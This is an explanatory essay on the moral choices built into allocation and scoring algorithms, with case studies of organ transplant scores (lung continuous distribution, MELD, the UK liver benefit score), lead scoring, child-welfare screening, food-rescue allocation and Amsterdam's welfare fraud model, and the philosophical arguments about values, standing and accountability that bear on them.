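The comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* include strong objections. A transplant recipient from California wrote that he had almost died waiting and that patients like him would die under the new weights. The directors of the lung program at Tampa General Hospital worried about older patients with scarred lungs, who already get fewer points for expected survival and may need lungs from farther away. They argued that hospitals that don't want to fly for lungs can already decline distant offers. Sinha argued that the change can't have been very urgent, since it took almost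 six months to implement.

Like the survey answers, these comments come from people who chose to respond. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, has joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in opposing the change. According to the Californian's comment, seventeen patient organizations signed the foundation's letter of protest to HRSA and the board. The signatures show that the opponents are organized and care a great deal, but the board can't learn from them how many of the patients who would gain from shorter trips, such as Martin, know that they would.

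HRSA's representatives had argued that the committee could watch the results and reverse course within months. The registry's representative was skeptical, because so few patients die on the lung list that a real increase in deaths might take much longer to detect. Patients might also be sicker by the time they got their lungs, which a count of deaths would miss. Minutes from OPTN (2026) show that in June 2026 staff were still building the public reports that would break down out-of-sequence offers by organ.

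### Kidneys and livers wait

OPTN's board approved continuous distribution for every organ in December 2018, according to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*. The liver committee published its concept paper in 2022. By then the kidney and pancreas committees, which had published theirs in 2021, were choosing terms and curves and requesting simulations, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*.

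HRSA then announced in *Modernization in Action* that OPTN would pause all new policy on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence offers, which affect every organ. When the board voted on the lung amendment in November 2025, members discussed what it might mean for restarting the other projects. Lungs are therefore the test case, and if giving distance more weight improves compliance, the kidney and liver committees can expect pressure to do the same.

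### A blood test that undercounted women

Livers meanwhile go largely by a much shorter formula. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, forecasts the risk of dying within about three months, and OPTN has used it to rank liver patients since 2002. The original version was

MELD = 3.78·ln(bilirubin) + 11.2·ln(INR) + 9.57·ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove. OPTN added blood sodium to the formula in 2016. The formula looked fairer than the system it replaced because it had no term for sex and relied less on doctors' judgment and time spent waiting.

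But creatinine comes from muscle, and women on average have less of it, so a woman can have a healthier-looking reading than a man whose kidneys are just as bad. Smaller patients also can't take a large liver, so many women have fewer suitable donors. In *Disparities in Liver Transplantation Before and After Introduction of the MELD Score* (2008), Moylan and colleagues reported that women on the waiting list under MELD were more likely than men to die or become too sick for a transplant.

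The correction took another 15 years. Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *MELD 3.0*, and OPTN adopted it in July 2023:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56·ln(bilirubin) + 0.82·(137 − sodium) − 0.24·(137 − sodium)·ln(bilirubin) + 9.09·ln(INR) + 11.14·ln(creatinine) + 1.85·(3.5 − albumin) − 1.83·(3.5 − albumin)·ln(creatinine) + 6

Suppose a man and a woman both have a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5, and normal levels of sodium and albumin, a protein the liver makes. His creatinine is 1.5 and hers is 1.2, which standard estimates treat as roughly equal kidney function. The old formula gives him a score of 19.0 and her 16.9. The new one gives him 19.2 and her 18.1, so a little over half of the original gap remains.

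In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the new formula reduced waiting-list deaths from 7,850 to 7,788, a drop of less than 1 percent. The benefit was larger for particular patients, since the formula moved a net 8.8 percent of those who died into a higher priority band. In March 2025, OPTN reported that one year after it updated its liver urgency policy, transplant rates among patients ranked by MELD had risen more for women than for men.

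The extra 1.33 points for women correct the forecast of who will die, but they don't help a small woman when a donated liver is too large for her. MELD has no term for height because height adds little to a forecast of death from liver disease. The lung score, by contrast, gives short patients points because fewer donors are suitable for them. A liver score modeled on the lung score could do the same, and the paused project might have settled whether it would.

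### Britain's five-year window

In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in the United Kingdom, began offering most livers from deceased donors by a national Transplant Benefit Score. Until then, hospitals had largely chosen among their own patients. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to make two forecasts:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

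The problem with ranking by benefit is that both forecasts stop at five years. The idea is appealing because a liver shouldn't go to somebody who would do nearly as well without it or who would die soon even with it. The figures below are invented.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years expected without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Years expected with one, first five years only | 4.7 | 4.2 |
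| **Benefit the score counts** | **1.7** | **2.7** |
| Years expected with one, no limit | 30 | 10 |
| Benefit with no limit | 27 | 8.5 |

Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their score. They also tend to live for decades with one, but the score leaves out any survival after the fifth year. The older patient therefore ranks first, although the younger one would gain three times as many years.

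People outside the health service did much to expose this. Murgia's Financial Times article *Algorithms are deciding who gets organ transplants* (2023) told the story of a young woman with liver disease. In it, a liver specialist in Birmingham said that patients under 45 couldn't score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues then calculated scores for modeled patients in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), and also found that the score disadvantaged younger people.

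In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia and colleagues reported that adding liver cancer to a very ill patient's record could lower the patient's score. The scheme forecasts survival for cancer patients with separate equations. Many of these patients join the list while their livers still work fairly well, so equations fitted to them may overestimate survival for someone who has both cancer and a failing liver.

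NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme by its overall results. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported lower mortality on the waiting list after the scheme began. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because deaths can fall overall while a smaller group waits longer than before. Somebody could reasonably prefer a short horizon because forecasts become unreliable after five years, and because counting every future year would push older patients far down the list. These are better defences of the scheme, but anyone who relies on them is choosing how to treat the young and the old, and ought to defend that choice.

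The American lung score also counts survival only up to five years, yet the Tampa directors complain that its survival term hurts older patients. It adds points for urgency and survival separately, with curves of different shapes, so the same cutoff can disadvantage different people in different scores.

### People the procedure doesn't reach

Because the formula and the board's minutes are public, readers can recalculate Ruth's score and see the reasons the board was given for not changing the formula. But publication did not reliably lead to corrections. Blood type O patients got a new curve within seven months, when an active committee was watching their transplant rates. Women waited 15 years after Moylan and colleagues' paper for a new formula, even though the creatinine term in the old one was public.

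The lung committee's survey, simulations and comment periods also could not represent people who never joined the list. Sinha argues that lung specialists see moderately ill patients getting no priority and so refer them later, when some have become too frail to benefit. The score ranks only patients whom a doctor has referred and a hospital has accepted, so no choice of weights can raise the rank of someone who was never referred.

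## Is choosing a term a moral decision, and whose decision is it?

The lung committee knew it was weighing ethical principles against each other, and its minutes record the argument. Most companies decide what their software should predict in ordinary project meetings that no outsider attends. Passi and Barocas (2019) can describe some of these meetings in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* because one of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company.

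### How one company defined a good lead

A subsidiary the paper calls CarCorp collected details from people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so dealers would keep paying for them. The staff had to decide what made a lead good, and their answer changed several times.

| A good lead is someone who... | Why the staff moved on |
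|---|---|
| earns enough, or wants a car the dealer has in stock | They disagreed about which mattered |
| can get a loan from a dealer | Dealers approve loans by different rules |
| can get a loan from this particular dealer | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| has a high credit score | CarCorp had only rough scores, for about a tenth of its leads |
| has a credit score above 500 | The model did little better than a coin flip near 500 |

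The last two steps depended heavily on which data CarCorp could get. US law kept it from obtaining exact credit scores without each person's consent, so it used overlapping ranges from other firms. One firm might use a range of 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Business analysts then told the data scientist, based on market research and word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. He could then merge all the lower ranges into one, but he still couldn't sort the many people in the 476 to 525 range. Free tax data didn't help, and he couldn't tell whether a commercial dataset would help until the company bought it. The company halted the project two months later.

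The definitions had very different consequences for borrowers. Suppose Dana has a score of 490, and a nearby dealer has often lent to people like her. Luis has a score of 510 but lives in a neighborhood where dealers have rarely approved anyone. A model that matches people to dealers by past approvals would send Dana to that dealer and give Luis poor odds of approval. A cutoff at 500 would drop Dana and pass Luis on to dealers.

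Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version is fairer. Matching gives more people some chance of a loan but repeats the dealers' existing biases, while the cutoff might lead dealers to consider people they had ignored. CarCorp's staff did not explicitly debate this. None of their definitions included whether the loan would be good for the borrower, who might have cared a great deal about the interest rate.

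This was one unfinished project at one company, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in several other projects there. The account also fits the care-management software, whose maker chose spending partly because the data already existed.

### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether technical work involves value judgments. Those who say it doesn't usually argue that a scientist may need values to choose a problem, but that this choice comes before the science and is not part of it. Choosing a term in an objective function is choosing a problem, so both sides could agree that it takes a value judgment and disagree only about whose job it is.

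In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. He thought it was too weak to argue only that they make them when choosing problems. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

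A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Let p be the probability that the batch is bad, L the loss from releasing a bad batch and M the loss from scrapping a good one. Releasing the batch has the lower expected loss if p·L < (1 − p)·M, which means

p < M / (M + L).

If poisoning people is 999 times as bad as wasting a good batch, a drug maker should release a batch only when the probability that it is toxic is below 1 in 1,000. If shipping defective buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the probability that they are defective can be as high as 1 in 5. A laboratory can estimate these probabilities, but it cannot measure how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

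Critics answered that a scientist could report the probability and let somebody else decide. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the claim that the probability is correct, which takes the same kind of judgment. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the criticism of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

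Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extends the argument to steps long before the conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which researchers at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant suspected of causing cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors each time. In 1990 seven experts could not agree and settled the count by majority vote. Counting every doubtful spot as a tumor risks needless regulation, while counting none of them risks people's health. Regulators relied on this study, and the 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules.

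Uber's one-second delay before hard braking fits this argument closely, because braking for nothing and braking too late can both injure people. If a false alarm is a tenth as bad as a missed pedestrian, the same arithmetic favors braking once the chance of a real hazard passes 1 in 11. Whoever chose the delay implicitly weighed one harm against the other, even if they discussed only braking.

### Whose losses count

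A second debate concerns standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. Suppose a $400 lock would prevent the theft of a television worth $500 to its owner and $200 to the burglar. The lock is worth buying if only the owner's loss counts, but not if the burglar's gain counts too, because the theft then costs society only $300. An analyst couldn't decide between these calculations by getting more accurate prices.

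Whittington and MacRae named criminals among the difficult cases, along with foreigners, fetuses, future generations and nonhuman entities. In reply, Trumbull's *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?* (1990) tried to settle particular cases from the method's underlying value assumptions, while Zerbe's 1991 *Comment* argued that the question of standing is no different from the question of rights. On Zerbe's view, the burglar's gain presumably doesn't count because he has no right to the television. Whittington and MacRae thought that analysts could not always resolve the problem but should treat it more explicitly. Economists have not settled the question, and Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues returned to it in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2022).

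Whittington and MacRae also listed four ways in which a person can have standing, and they show how little of it the café owner has on X:

- She can take part in the decision. In principle, she could propose a code change to X's engineers.
- An analyst can count her preferences. X counts only the viewer's predicted reactions.
- An analyst can count her welfare if she can't express a preference. The published formula has no term for the welfare of people whom a post discusses.
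- Other people whom she did not choose can represent her. Viewers who might report the post do this, but in the earlier example their predicted reports took far less from its score than predicted replies added.

She therefore depends almost entirely on strangers' willingness to report the post. An engineer who doubled the weight on reports would give those strangers more influence, but their reports might still be a poor measure of how much the post hurt her.

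Under Zerbe's approach, whether her loss counts would depend on the law. It would count if the post was defamatory, but perhaps not if it was merely cruel. The law seems insufficient on its own, since people can have reasons to protect someone from cruelty that no court would enforce. But it gives a designer a starting point, because a loss that the law already recognizes is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

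### When leaving a benefit out is fair

In *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003), Brock gives good reasons to doubt that designers should include every interest they can find. He asks whether people who set priorities in health care should count benefits outside health, such as the money an employer saves when a worker recovers.

In one example, two groups have the same disease and would suffer the same disability, but group A is employed and group B is retired. Treating group A also saves employers money, so a formula that counted every benefit would put group A first.

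Brock's main objection is that this would be unfair to B. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's distinction between a claim, which is a duty owed to the patient herself, and other reasons for treating her. If medical need creates a claim to treatment, both groups have the same claim. The employers' savings give a planner a reason to treat A, but nobody owes A more because of them. If there isn't enough medicine for everyone, those with equal claims should have an equal chance of getting it, perhaps through a lottery.

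He takes another argument from Frances Kamm, who starts from Kant's rule against treating people solely as means. The people in A can hardly complain of being used, since they need and want the treatment. The planner instead wrongs the people in B, by turning them away solely because they are of no use to the employers.

In practice, benefits outside health are also hard to estimate, and prejudice can easily distort the estimates. For example, economists who valued patients by their work might undervalue what women do at home.

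The argument for counting such benefits is that they are real and the money saved could meet other people's needs. Brock calls the fairness objection strong but "not fully decisive," and he thinks its force depends on who is choosing. A legislature dividing money between hospitals and highways should count the economic effects of both, or hospitals will lose out. But a doctor choosing between two patients should ignore what each is worth to an employer.

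Choosing who gets a lung is close to the doctor's situation. Suppose Martin owns a firm with fifty employees who will lose their jobs if he dies. The lung score leaves out their interest in his survival, and on Brock's argument it should, because otherwise Ruth would rank lower than Martin for having no employees.

The points for past organ donors are harder to judge. If the transplant network owes something to a person who gave away a kidney, she has a claim to the points. If the points exist to encourage other people to donate, she gets them because she is useful, which is close to what Brock objects to. She gets 4.72 points in either case, so someone has to ask the committee why it awards them.

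The delivery service would struggle to defend its first formula in this way. If it counted the sleep of people on the back streets, it would use some extra time and fuel, but it would not be neglecting anyone with an equal claim to quiet.

### Aims that somebody else set

An engineer may reply that she carries out aims that others had the right to set. A company may lawfully pursue profit, and the textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* treats a firm's appraisal from its investors' point of view as a recognized kind of analysis, separate from an appraisal for society as a whole. Douglas reports that the philosopher Ernan McMullin took a related position on science, holding that judgments about the practical consequences of error belong to the people who apply the results.

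Douglas answers that people tend to treat what scientists affirm as authoritative, so scientists can foresee that others will act on their mistakes. She also answers that scientists make many of the choices so early that the people who use the result never hear of them.

Her second answer describes the care-management software well. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, which was a legitimate aim. But the maker still had to choose whether to predict spending or illness, and that choice strongly affected which patients ranked highest. A doctor using the software saw a risk score and couldn't tell from it that there had been other options. The maker can fairly say that hospitals also hoped to save money, but hospitals could not have approved a trade-off between cost and illness that nobody had shown them.

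An instruction excuses the person who follows it only for the choices it settles. When Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favor meaningful interactions, he did not say that a furious comment should count as much as a kind one. If he had, much of the responsibility for that choice would have moved to him.

The problem may also lie in the instruction an analyst is given. Passi and Barocas describe how some American universities use data to set financial aid. A university can spend $20,000 on one poor student's full tuition, or it can offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four would then pay $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 over four years. One writer they cite says the goal was wrong before the data work began, and another says that data mining itself encourages universities to ask such questions. Passi and Barocas find both accounts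 incomplete because they leave out the work in which staff decide what counts as a good student and how to trade quality against cost and diversity. An analyst on such a project did not choose the university's goal, but she probably understands better than the trustees whom it will exclude.

### Protection from another department

It can also be reasonable to leave an interest for someone else to consider. Brock quotes the political theorist Robert Goodin on how governments divide their work. A health minister spends her budget on health and neglects the effects on farming or employment because "that's not my department." If research on a disease would also help farmers, the Department of Agriculture can add its own money.

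This arrangement works when the other department exists, knows about the effect and has the power to act. Several institutions looked after children getting off school buses in Austin. The school district could ask Waymo to keep its cars away but couldn't make the company agree. Federal regulators have more power, but they began investigating only after cars had passed stopped buses. A planner's designer could have relied on these institutions for some protection, but not to prevent the first violation.

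Brock also sees a problem with the happier version of Goodin's example. If the Department of Agriculture pays for more research on one disease, patients with that disease gain an advantage over equally sick patients whose illness has no connection with farming. Outside interests then affect the outcome even though the health department kept them out of its own priorities.

### What nobody thought of

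Rudner warns against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly," which implies that people can make a decision without noticing it. This counts against perhaps the most natural defense, that nobody can decide a question that never came up. Rudner partly accepts that defense, though. He wonders whether the physicists who built the first atomic bomb ever consciously asked how unlikely a runaway chain reaction had to be before they went ahead.

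The MELD score for liver patients includes a creatinine term that makes many women's kidneys look healthier than they are. If nobody who adopted the formula in 2002 had thought of this, it would be strange to say they had decided to rank women lower, even though that was the effect.

After Moylan and colleagues reported the disparity in 2008, people at the transplant network kept the formula with that evidence available to them. They could reasonably have taken some time to find the cause and test a replacement, but it is difficult to explain fifteen years that way.

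Ignorance is also a weaker excuse when the facts would have been easy to learn. Stanford's leaders could have found their mistake in a few minutes by sorting a list of names, while the people who adopted MELD would have needed a study of how creatinine readings relate to kidney function in women and men. It seems fair to expect more of Stanford, even if both groups were equally unaware of their formulas' effects.

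### Effects, reasons and blame

People who argue about whether choosing a term is "a moral decision" may be asking whether the choice affects something important in people's lives, whether someone made it for moral reasons, or whether someone deserves blame for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) takes its account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this account, a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by acting faultily, so a bad effect alone is not enough for blame.

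| Choice | Effect on people | Reasons behind it | Grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCorp's cutoff at 500 | None, because the project stopped | Available data and convenience | Little, since nobody came to harm |
| Spending as the measure of need | Sicker Black patients missed places in care programs | Available data, industry practice, saving money | Debatable before 2019, stronger for anyone who kept it afterwards |
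| Five points for an angry reaction | More misinformation and toxic posts in feeds | A belief that the reaction showed a stronger impression | Fairly strong, since an employee had asked about the risk early on |
| More weight on distance for lungs | Some patients lose offers to others nearby | Compliance, weighed against patients' access | Depends on whether the board judged well, since it had heard the objections |

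Most of the choices in this table were moral decisions in the first sense. Only the lung board clearly made one in the second sense, but that doesn't make its decision right. Brock's argument shows that an omission can be deliberate and significant for the people left out, and still be fair.

The columns also call for different responses. If a choice has serious effects that nobody has considered, the people responsible for the system should consider them, whether or not anyone was at fault. Asking first who is to blame can discourage this, because people who expect blame have a reason not to examine the effects.

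### Many hands

It is hard to say who at CarCorp chose to drop people with scores below 500. The project manager asked only for better leads. The business team decided that better meant easier to finance, the data scientists rejected the dealers' data as too thin, and the analysts supplied the number 500. The data scientist who used that number was trying to reconcile overlapping ranges. If the project had succeeded, Dana would have lost her chance of a loan through steps that each looked minor to the person taking them.

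In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers she described. When many people build a system, it is hard to tell whose action caused a harm. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, so errors seem to be nobody's fault. People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Companies own software but use their terms of service to deny liability for what it does.

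The first three barriers all appear in the earlier cases. When Ethel Jacobs lost hours of home care in Arkansas, the researchers, state officials, software company and assessors could each blame someone else. The program mishandled cerebral palsy because of a coding error, which sounds like bad luck, but somebody could have tested the program on a few known patients before cutting anyone's hours. Stanford blamed the computer when it said its algorithm had made an error.

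Each person in a long chain of contributors can still bear substantial responsibility. If five people could each have spotted a mistake with an hour's work, each failed to do something easy, and the presence of the other four is a poor excuse. It is a better excuse for an assessor in Arkansas who saw one person's answers at a time and had no say in the formula.

Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, such as a court or an oversight committee. The second party can question and judge that conduct, and may impose sanctions. Anyone setting up such a relationship has to specify who must answer to whom, for what and under which circumstances. The party that answers need not have caused the harm, and may be a corporate officer or the government official who bought the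 system.

The duty to explain a choice of terms is separate from the duty to pay for harm it causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, which is mainly about who must legally compensate the victims. An organization can name someone to answer for its list of terms before anything has gone wrong and without deciding who would be at fault. The sensible choice is someone who can change the list and find out whom it affects. At CarCorp, that was probably the project manager or a more senior executive, since the data scientist could not make dealers share their approvals or buy better data on his own.

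In Arkansas, the Department of Human Services had that power. Two courts held it accountable for its notices and procedures, but not for using a home-care formula that did not account for diabetes.

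## Which project reviews have treated the choice as a moral question?

Some organizations have asked ethicists, citizens or their own clients to examine a system before relying on it. Such a review can deal thoroughly with privacy, training and bias and still leave the objective alone. Four tests show how far the reviewers dealt with the objective itself:

- Did they ask whose interests had a term?
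- Could they change the list of terms?
- Did they do their work before deployment?
- Did anyone publish the reasons?

The process behind the 2023 lung score passes all four. The cases below are more mixed.

### An ethics review in Allegheny County

Since 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which calls about possible child neglect to investigate. The model scores every child in a household from 1 to 20. The county commissioned an ethical analysis of the model's design from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, who studies child and family services at Berkeley.

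Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, worked through nine issues, including consent, stigma, racial disparity, staff training and whether the county could offer families any effective help. They mainly argued that screeners already make these decisions, with errors and biases of their own, so the tool only has to do better than they do. They found the tool "ethically appropriate," subject to their recommendations, and thought it hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using "the most accurate predictive instrument."

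The comparison with existing practice is fair, but Dare and Gambrill never asked whether removal from home was the right outcome to predict. An accurate forecast of the wrong outcome can still rank people badly, as forecasts of medical spending did. The county's tool forecasts whether the county will remove a child from home into foster care within two years. Removal is the agency's own decision, and the tool uses it as a proxy for danger. If two children face the same danger, but the agency is more likely to remove the one whose mother appears in more of its records, an accurate forecast of removals will give that child the higher score.

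Dare and Gambrill came close to treating the choice as a moral question when they discussed race. The tool's developers had found that race affected the county's decisions about referring and placing children, so a model trained on those decisions could repeat the bias. Dare and Gambrill compared this with predictive policing, where biased records of past stops lead to more stops. They thought the county's tool was different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and an offer of help. That gives some protection to a family whose score is too high, if the investigation really does help. It doesn't protect a child in danger whose family the agency knows little about, because a low score may mean that nobody visits.

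The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) describes how the county acted on the advice. The county gave screeners three hours of training on the tool's meaning and limits, restricted access to the scores and hired two organizations to evaluate the results. It also promised to revisit the model within a year and update the weights if necessary. It reported no change to the outcome the model predicts.

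On some points, the county took less from the review than its response suggests. Dare and Gambrill had called for protocols on using data about relatives who were not the subject of a call. The county replied that this was not a relevant concern because screeners could already see the data. The reviewers had also pointed to evidence that racial disparities shrank when staff had to check on a family in person before deciding, as they did for children under seven. The county lowered the age limit for these mandatory checks and expanded discretionary ones, which was an odd response because the evidence was about mandatory checks.

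Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page places the review before implementation, and the analysis describes the tool in the future tense. But the published analysis and response are dated April 2017, so the public seems to have received the reasons after the county had begun scoring families. Publication was also incomplete. Eubanks (2018), a political scientist and critic of the tool, praised the county for listing its predictors but complained that the county and the developers had refused her request for the weights. She wrote that without the weights, an outsider couldn't tell whether a given fact raised or lowered a family's score.

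### A later audit of the same tool

The county eventually gave the weights to researchers. Gerchick and colleagues used them, along with records of past referrals, for an audit that the American Civil Liberties Union summarizes in *The Devil is in the Details*. They treated each design choice as a policy decision, including the threshold for deciding which predictors to keep, which the developers had described in a footnote as "rather arbitrary." A different threshold could have changed whether a parent's mental health diagnosis affected the chance of an investigation.

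One choice Gerchick and colleagues examined was how to combine the scores of several children. Dare and Gambrill had mentioned in their summary that the tool reports the highest score in the household, and had raised no objection. Gerchick and colleagues imagine a call about the youngest of three children, who are aged 5, 10 and 15 and have scores of 5, 10 and 18. Under the county's rules, a household enters the "high-risk protocol" if anyone in it scores at least 18 and it includes a child under 16. The county then investigates the family unless a supervisor intervenes, even though the child the call is about has a low score.

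This rule affects large families most. Scores from 18 to 20 cover the top 15 percent of children in the data used to set the scale. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.85³) of including at least one such score, compared with 15 percent for a household with one child. Siblings share much of the same family record, so the real difference is probably smaller. In the audit, the rule classed 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households as high risk.

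There is a case for the county's rule, because its staff have to assess every child in a home, and a danger to the oldest matters just as much if the caller mentioned the youngest. But a screener who sees one number can't tell which child it belongs to. According to the ACLU of Florida, the researchers found that the county could have built the tool or presented its results in other ways that might have discriminated less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy as the developers defined it. The county did not respond to requests for comment.

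Gerchick and colleagues also noticed the problem with the target variable. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to removal, and the removal then appears to confirm the score. They cited this as a reason to distrust accuracy claims but did not study other outcomes the tool might predict. Their audit came seven years after launch, and they had no power to change anything.

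The county again commissioned ethics reviews for Hello Baby, a later program for families with babies. Veale's *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling* (2019) has a section on whether targeting families was proportionate, which is closer to a question about the objective. The county published a response to his review and to a second one in 2020.

### Letting a food charity's users write the formula

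In Allegheny, officials made the decisions with advice from experts. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to give the people affected more direct control. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees chose who received each donation, often based on convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations were getting 70 percent of the donations. A formula that minimized driving would have favored wealthier areas, where many donors are.

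The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, people who worked at recipient organizations, and the charity's own staff. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organizations should get a donation. Software then fitted a weighted sum to each participant's answers, giving each their own objective function. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, and ten of them chose the fitted version as the one that represented them better.

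Writing a rule and comparing particular cases could produce different priorities from the same person. One staff member favored poor neighborhoods in her written rule but gave more weight to travel time when she compared cases, because the cases reminded her of her daily work. She decided that the model fitted to her comparisons better reflected what mattered in practice. If the charity had used only one method, it would have mistaken the result for her settled view.

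For each donation, every participant's formula ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. All but one of the participants thought that the groups should have unequal influence, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The rankings in this example are invented:

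| Group and share of votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | Near pantry | Middle pantry | Far pantry |
| Recipient organizations, 24 | Far pantry | Middle pantry | Near pantry |
| Volunteers, 19 | Near pantry | Far pantry | Middle pantry |
| Donors, 11 | Far pantry | Middle pantry | Near pantry |

The near pantry wins with 130 points, against 89 for the far one and 81 for the middle one. With equal shares of 25, the far pantry would win by 125 points to 100. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the division of votes determines who gets the food. In the actual system, three employees shared the 46 votes, which gave each of them about five times the influence of a person from a recipient organization.

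Participants had much less control over the list of terms. The researchers compiled it from earlier interviews with the same kinds of people, keeping factors that came up often and had reliable data. They ended up with eight, including travel time, poverty, access to fresh food and the time since the last donation. How quickly an organization could hand out food also seemed important to interviewees, but it isn't among the eight.

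The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters represented them instead. One of the recipient organizations was an animal shelter, whose animals were represented in much the same way as the families at a food pantry. The participants who gave their race were almost all white, and Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely.

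Lee and colleagues tested the combined formula on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organizations that received least got about 20 percent of donations, compared with 5 percent when employees assigned them. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. This is good evidence that the charity didn't have to choose between fairness and short drives, though a test on old records can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

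Staff also learned from the exercise that they had been wrong to assume volunteers cared mostly about short drives. The volunteers' formulas varied a good deal, and one employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from people who complained. If the staff had written the formula alone, they might have given driving time a large weight on behalf of volunteers who didn't want that.

### Asking the public about patients

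Kidney exchanges arrange swaps among patients whose donors are incompatible with them, and software chooses among the possible sets of swaps. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public which facts about a patient should affect that choice. They then had people choose between invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and used the answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient.

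In simulations, patients ranked lowest by the weights were less likely to get a kidney, but changing the exact weights made little difference if the ranking stayed the same. The weights only broke ties between plans with the same number of transplants. Arranging as many transplants as possible came first, and the survey didn't ask participants whether it should.

A weight learned this way also doesn't show people's reasons. One person may favor a light drinker because she expects the kidney to last longer, and another because he thinks heavy drinkers deserve less. Many people would accept the medical reason and reject the moral one, yet both answers shift the weight in the same direction. The researchers could have asked for reasons and excluded some, but then they would have been deciding for the public which values were acceptable.

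People also disagree, which a single set of weights does not show. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses the same survey data to estimate a range of views. Its method draws from that range each time the software looks for swaps, so minority views guide some of the decisions.

Neither method gives patients any special say. That may matter, because there is some evidence that outsiders are poor judges of what affected people want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of AI in decisions about welfare benefits. People who didn't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted such systems, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately.

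### Amsterdam asks benefit recipients

Amsterdam asked the people affected by Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, and they told the city to stop. The city had begun work on the model in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants were finding nothing wrong, and each one could delay money that the applicant needed. City staff hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

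Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of Amsterdam's welfare model, and their investigation also appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, recalled the council asking city staff, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

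In March 2022 the council formally advised the city to end the project. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also considered the use of age as a sign of risk discriminatory, and objected to the lack of democratic control. The 3 percent figure somewhat understates what the model might have found, because the model searched for serious errors as well as fraud. But the council was right that most applicants had nothing to gain from the search.

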